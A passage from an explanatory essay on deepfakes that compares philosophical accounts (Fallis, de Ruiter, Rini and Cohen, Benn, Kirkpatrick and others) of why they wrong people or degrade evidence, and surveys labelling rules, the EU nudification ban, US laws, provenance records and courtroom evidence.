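Rini and Cohen describe several harms to the person shown, without taking up de Ruiter's account. Their most original argument is that a deepfake can do harm even if nobody believes it. They retell a legend, probably untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that an opponent has sex with pigs. An aide protests that nobody will believe it, and Johnson replies that he just wants to make him deny it. A deepfake of the scene would make it even harder for the opponent to stay silent. People suffer what Rini and Cohen call illocutionary harm when someone illegitimately forces them to say something they did not want to say.

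Rini and Cohen also fear that a series of altered videos could make a victim doubt their own memory. In one experiment, participants who saw fake footage of themselves cheating in a gambling game were willing to sign false confessions. These harms all require some effect on the victim, so they cannot explain what is wrong in Öhman's case. Rini and Cohen also describe sexual deepfakes as "virtual domination", in which a man turns a particular woman into a digital toy. This view might explain the wrong in Öhman's case, and it resembles de Ruiter's remark about coercion.

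The philosophers Story and Jenkins are even closer to de Ruiter. Kirkpatrick reports their argument that people have a right against others tampering with their social identity, and that anyone who deliberately spreads inaccurate sexual representations of them violates that right. The best argument for this is that people choose what to reveal to an employer, a parent or a lover, and a sexual deepfake in circulation takes some of that choice away. But Story and Jenkins think it is "not obvious" that someone who makes such a video and keeps it strictly private does anything inherently wrong.

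Benn, who mentions de Ruiter only in a note, starts from ordinary sexual photographs. If the owner of a rented flat secretly films a couple having sex there, he or she wrongs them, because consenting to sex is not consenting to a recording. An image can be "of" someone because it looks like them or because it derives from a photograph of them. Either connection can survive editing, so a sexual deepfake requires consent just as a sexual photograph does. This argument does not depend on disputed evidence about how pornography affects its viewers. Benn doubts that a single pixel of skin colour from the original photograph is enough, but she leaves open exactly how much must survive. She thinks some other uses, such as advertisements and fake political speeches, may also require consent, but gives no general rule for which ones do.

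Flattery and Miller's *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* (2024) bears on de Ruiter's question of whether a deepfake deceives. On their account, people act dishonestly when they intentionally distort the facts as they see them, in a setting where they understand that others expect facts. This explains well what is wrong with many political deepfakes, and it helps to assign blame. Someone who shares a fake believing it is real is not dishonest, but someone who does not care whether it is real may be.

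For a label to be enough, the maker must add it to prevent deception and must believe it will work, which is hard for anyone who expects others to crop it out. In 2018 a Belgian political party released a crude deepfake of Donald Trump that ended with him calling the video fake. Rini and Cohen note that some commenters apparently still thought it was real.

Flattery and Miller disagree with de Ruiter about a malaria campaign in which David Beckham appears to speak nine languages. She thinks it deceives nobody, since the voices are clearly not his. They call it partly dishonest because it shows him speaking languages that he did not speak. They say the same of the Dalí Museum's deepfake of Dalí greeting visitors. This seems too harsh, because visitors who know that Dalí is dead will hardly expect the footage to be genuine.

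But they do not equate dishonesty with wrongness, since people who lied to the Gestapo to protect Jews were dishonest and did nothing wrong. Posting a sexual deepfake on a forum where everyone expects fakes isn't usually dishonest either, so the woman in it must have a complaint other than dishonesty.

Of these writers, only Kirkpatrick argues against de Ruiter at length. He thinks people have an interest in deciding who may do what with their image, even when nothing else in their lives depends on it. Someone who trespasses in a house and damages nothing still wrongs the owner, because the owner gets to decide who comes in. Sturino takes the comparison literally in *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights* and treats a person's likeness as private property.

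Kirkpatrick's view explains the secret deepfake and the copied scene better than de Ruiter's does. It also seems to imply that a maker who never asked for permission has done wrong even if the person would have given it. But Kirkpatrick holds that a label does not remove the wrong, just as admitting to a forgery does not excuse it. Satirists would then need a politician's permission to use a realistic deepfake, however clearly they labelled it. De Ruiter's right, as she words it, has the same result, but her reasons leave satirists a partial defence, because a joke that everyone understands does little to change how others know the politician.

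## What do the two arguments imply for policy on AI-generated disinformation?

On Fallis's account, a remedy helps if it raises the likelihood ratio of videos, either because fewer convincing fakes circulate or because viewers get better at telling them from genuine recordings. The feelings of the person in the video don't affect whether a remedy helps. De Ruiter leaves the legal form of her proposed right to others, but the obvious version would let people forbid a deepfake of themselves or have it removed, whether or not it fools anyone.

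The two approaches often agree. An unlabelled deepfake of a politician taking a bribe deprives voters of good evidence and wrongs the politician. But they can differ when a website posts a sexual deepfake of a woman without her consent, under a label nobody could miss. As long as the label stays attached, viewers are unlikely to believe anything false, and genuine videos remain as informative as before. On de Ruiter's view, the website has still wronged her.

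Fallis's argument can apply to a fake picture of an explosion even when de Ruiter's does not. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, and US share prices briefly dipped. Such pictures make real footage of explosions less informative, but they don't violate anyone's right to self-representation if no identifiable person appears in them.

A politician who took a bribe may also dismiss a genuine recording of it as a deepfake. De Ruiter's right does not apply, because nobody has made a deepfake of the event. On Fallis's account, the excuse can work because other people's deepfakes have made it more plausible. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, cite a study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine. The most common deepfake-related misinformation in those posts was real media that people had called fake.

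| Case | Does it make videos worse evidence? (Fallis) | Does it wrong the person shown? (de Ruiter) | Most relevant measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled fake of a politician taking a bribe | Yes | Yes | EU labelling duty, US state election laws, Danish proposal |
| Labelled sexual deepfake without consent | Hardly, while the label stays on | Yes | EU nudification ban, US TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Fabricated explosion with nobody identifiable | Yes | No | EU labelling duty |
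| Genuine recording dismissed as fake | It exploits damage that other fakes have done | No | Provenance records, court procedure |

### Labelling rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, mostly protects viewers. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a form that software can read. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell the audience that it was made with AI. According to *EU AI Act update*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the label must be clear when people first see or hear the deepfake. The rules are lighter for works that are evidently artistic or satirical.

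The labelling duty covers the explosion. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles "existing" people, places or events. In its guidelines of July 2026, the European Commission (2026) interprets this to include anything that could plausibly exist, even if it is invented, and leaves out only things like dragons or elephants driving cars. The test is whether the content could mislead the audience that the maker should expect, including any children or elderly people in it. The maker need not intend to deceive anyone. This test is close to Fallis's idea of a false positive, which also depends on who is watching.

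The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) gave providers whose generators were already on the market four more months, until 2 December, to start marking their output. According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, deepfakes made before August need no label. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for failing to mark output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

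If marks exposed half the fakes in the earlier invented example, a viewer's justified confidence in an unmarked video of a bribe would rise from about 34% to 51%. But the fakes that matter most may stay unmarked. The labelling duty does not bind private individuals, and a foreign propaganda service is unlikely to obey it. The Act requires the companies that provide generators to mark content, but the Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

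Labels also don't help the woman in the sexual deepfake. The Commission accepts the general point that a label must not influence decisions about whether content is illegal under other laws.

### Do labels and warnings work?

Labelling rules are based on the assumption that viewers will disregard a video they know is fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). In three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral transgression. Some of them first read a warning that the video was fake. Even after an explicit warning, most participants relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that the way they framed the task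 contributed to the result.

If viewers outside the laboratory react similarly, a deepfake of a bribe harms the politician even if it is labelled. De Ruiter could then object on both her grounds, since it would override his wishes and change how others see him.

General warnings have a different drawback. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow describe two online survey experiments they ran in the United States. Telling participants about deepfakes made them more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, including the real ones, and did not make them better at spotting manipulated videos.

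Some loss of trust in video is reasonable where fakes have become common. But a warning that lowers belief in fake and genuine videos alike doesn't help viewers tell them apart. They end up with fewer false beliefs but also fewer true ones.

It is unclear how much persuasion labels could prevent. Ching and colleagues searched for experiments and surveys published up to April 2024 and found 22 that met their criteria. The results were inconclusive on whether deepfakes persuade people more than other misinformation. Many of the experiments had no comparison, such as the same false claim in writing, so they could not show whether the video itself made a difference. The review also predates the generators of 2025.

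### Laws that protect the person shown

The law closest to de Ruiter's concern is a ban that the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act. The European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the law if it offers an app for this purpose, or if it offers a general-purpose generator without reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

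The ban requires actual consent, as Benn does, whether or not the person would object. The consent must cover the particular image or video. The ban would therefore probably protect the actor who willingly filmed a scene that someone then copied with a body double, even though the copy shows nothing new about him.

The ban covers AI systems that make such material, whether or not anyone shares the result. This matters for Öhman's case of a man who makes a sexual deepfake that nobody else will ever see. He would not break the Act's rules for users, which do not cover purely personal activity, but no company may supply him with an app to make it.

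The ban covers only intimate material, so it excludes a realistic video of a fully dressed woman grovelling to her employer, even though such a video would violate the right de Ruiter defends. It also exempts edits that neither expose more of someone's body nor change the sexual activity shown. A defendant might argue that this exemption covers swapping a face into an existing sex scene, though the result is new footage of a different person.

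A policy on disinformation has reason to cover sexual deepfakes, even though many of them deceive nobody. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, argue that they overwhelmingly affect women and have a "silencing effect" that limits democratic participation. If a woman leaves politics to avoid such treatment, public debate suffers a loss that Fallis's account cannot capture.

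In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms must also remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Unlike the EU ban, the Act does not forbid making a deepfake and keeping it private. It covers a fake only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not tell it from an authentic image. Someone might therefore try to escape the law by stamping "fake" across the picture, and on de Ruiter's view it would be wrong if that worked.

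In 2025 the Danish government proposed a right much closer to de Ruiter's. It would amend copyright law so that people could object when others share realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, sexual or not. The proposal made an exception for satire and parody, which de Ruiter's wording lacks and probably needs. It would cover the fake bribe but not the fake explosion, and because it concerned sharing, it would not cover a deepfake kept secret.

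### Election deepfakes and free speech

More than twenty US states have passed laws against deceptive deepfakes in elections. These laws apply most directly to the fake bribe, and they can serve both the voters and the politician. They also restrict political speech, which the First Amendment strongly protects. *Deepest Fakes* explains that the government can generally restrict deepfakes only if they fall into a category of speech that courts have never protected, such as fraud, or if the law passes the strictest form of judicial review.

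In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California election laws in a suit brought by Christopher Kohls and others. Kohls had made a parody of a campaign advertisement in which a synthetic voice resembling Kamala Harris's mocks her candidacy. One law prohibited people from distributing materially deceptive election content, and the judge found that it violated the First Amendment. The other required large platforms to remove or label such content, which conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

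The first of these rulings exposes a problem for both philosophers. A state that wants to keep the likelihood ratio high has a reason to suppress convincing fakes before anyone has established whether they mislead, and it will suppress some satire as a result. If the state instead enforced de Ruiter's right as she words it, Harris could forbid the parody even if everybody understood that it was one. Laws on sexual deepfakes have less of this problem because they rarely restrict an argument about public affairs, although *Deepest Fakes* cites one commentator who considers even these laws probably unconstitutional.

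### Protecting genuine recordings

None of these laws helps much when a politician falsely calls a genuine recording fake. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether the tactic works. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. Politicians who claimed the story was misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video.

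So video still had considerable force as evidence when the researchers ran these experiments between 2020 and 2022. It may have less now that anyone can generate a realistic scene from a typed description.

A provenance record, which is data attached to a file showing its origin and editing history, could make such denials harder. Under the main industry standard, C2PA, a camera or editing program signs the record cryptographically so that software can detect later tampering. In Fallis's terms, a video with a valid record is a different signal from the same video without one, and has a higher likelihood ratio because fakers can rarely produce it.

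The earlier invented example had 500 genuine videos of bribes and 950 fakes among 20,000 politicians. Suppose that 300 of the genuine videos have valid records, and that 19 of the fakes do too, perhaps because someone pointed a signing camera at a screen. The ratio for a video with a record is then 300, and a viewer can be 94% confident that the bribe happened. The videos without records are 200 genuine ones and 931 fakes. Their ratio is about 4, and justified confidence in them falls from 34% to 18%.

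This loss depends on how common the records are. If only 50 of the genuine videos had them, justified confidence in the rest would be 33%, almost the same as before. As records spread, people without a suitable camera lose credibility, and so do people who remove the records for their own safety, as a bystander who films soldiers shooting at a crowd might. A valid record also can't rule out a staged scene or a false caption.

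### Recordings in court

Law professors disagree about whether courts need new rules for recordings. *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (Cheng 2026) describes several proposals. Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm would admit a suspected fake only if the side offering it shows that its value as evidence outweighs the risk of prejudice. Rebecca Delfino would have the judge decide first whether a recording is more likely than not authentic, and John LaMonaca would require corroboration. The committee that advises on the federal rules of evidence has so far held back from recommending such a rule, though in late 2024 it favoured drafting one to keep in reserve.

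Cheng thinks the existing rules are enough. People's initial trust in each kind of evidence depends on how common forgery is. They rarely question a banknote, because counterfeits are rare, but they treat a witness's word with more caution. If deepfakes become common, jurors will trust recordings less and pay more attention to who is presenting them. This is Fallis's argument applied to the law, but Cheng's conclusion is more optimistic.

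Courts have also dealt with distrusted images before. They traditionally treated a photograph as an illustration of what a witness said, so a witness had to vouch for it. Surveillance cameras made this impractical because often nobody had seen the event, so courts began to accept footage if the process that produced it was reliable. Cheng points out that deepfakes could make it sensible to require a witness again.

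*Deepest Fakes* likewise relies on cross-examination and context, even for fakes that nobody can detect. But it expects convincing fakes to be more common in trials than elsewhere, because each side badly wants to win. Its suggestion that whatever solves the problem in court could also solve it outside seems too hopeful. A trial gives jurors days to consider a video and an opponent with every reason to attack it, while a voter may see the same video for ten seconds on a phone. Cheng also worries that if recordings are only as credible as the people presenting them, jurors in a polarised society may simply believe their own side. The same worry applies outside court.

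### Could honest politics make deepfakes more dangerous?

Cavedon-Taylor (2025) argues in *Deepfakes and Democracy* that people usually look for the danger to democracy in the wrong place. If deepfakes could easily swing elections, they should have done so by now. In 2023 Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign used fake pictures of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, a health official many Republicans disliked. Half a year later DeSantis dropped out and endorsed Trump. An analysis of similar attempts in ten other countries that year found little effect on results. But deepfakes have clearly harmed women. One woman, whom the BBC called Jodie, found that a close friend from university had made and circulated deepfake images of her.

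Cavedon-Taylor thinks political deepfakes have little effect because politics is already full of spin and lies. Voters discount most of what they come across, so a fake is hardly worth making. He does not think better technology will change this, because fakes are already good enough to fool someone glancing at a phone.

This leads to the catch-22. If reforms made politicians much more honest, voters would probably become more trusting, and deepfakes would then deceive more of them. But without reform, the lying continues. Deepfakes therefore give us a reason against reform, though other reasons may outweigh it. Cavedon-Taylor presents this as a possibility to prepare for and makes no prediction.

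The evidence from elections is fairly weak. If a candidate uses a deepfake and loses, that shows little about the deepfake's effect, and researchers could easily miss a shift of one or two percentage points. Even if the effect is small, voters who dismiss every video avoid false beliefs only by missing true ones, which Fallis also counts as a loss of knowledge.

The catch-22 also assumes that trust in politicians would spread to videos from unknown sources. Cavedon-Taylor finds this plausible because politicians' dishonesty is a main cause of voters' scepticism. One objection is that reformers could tackle deepfakes at the same time. He replies that the two problems need different solutions, since politicians have duties to voters that a foreign forger does not. That is true, but a government can pursue both. Provenance records, for example, could let voters trust verified recordings more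 without becoming more likely to believe unverified ones.
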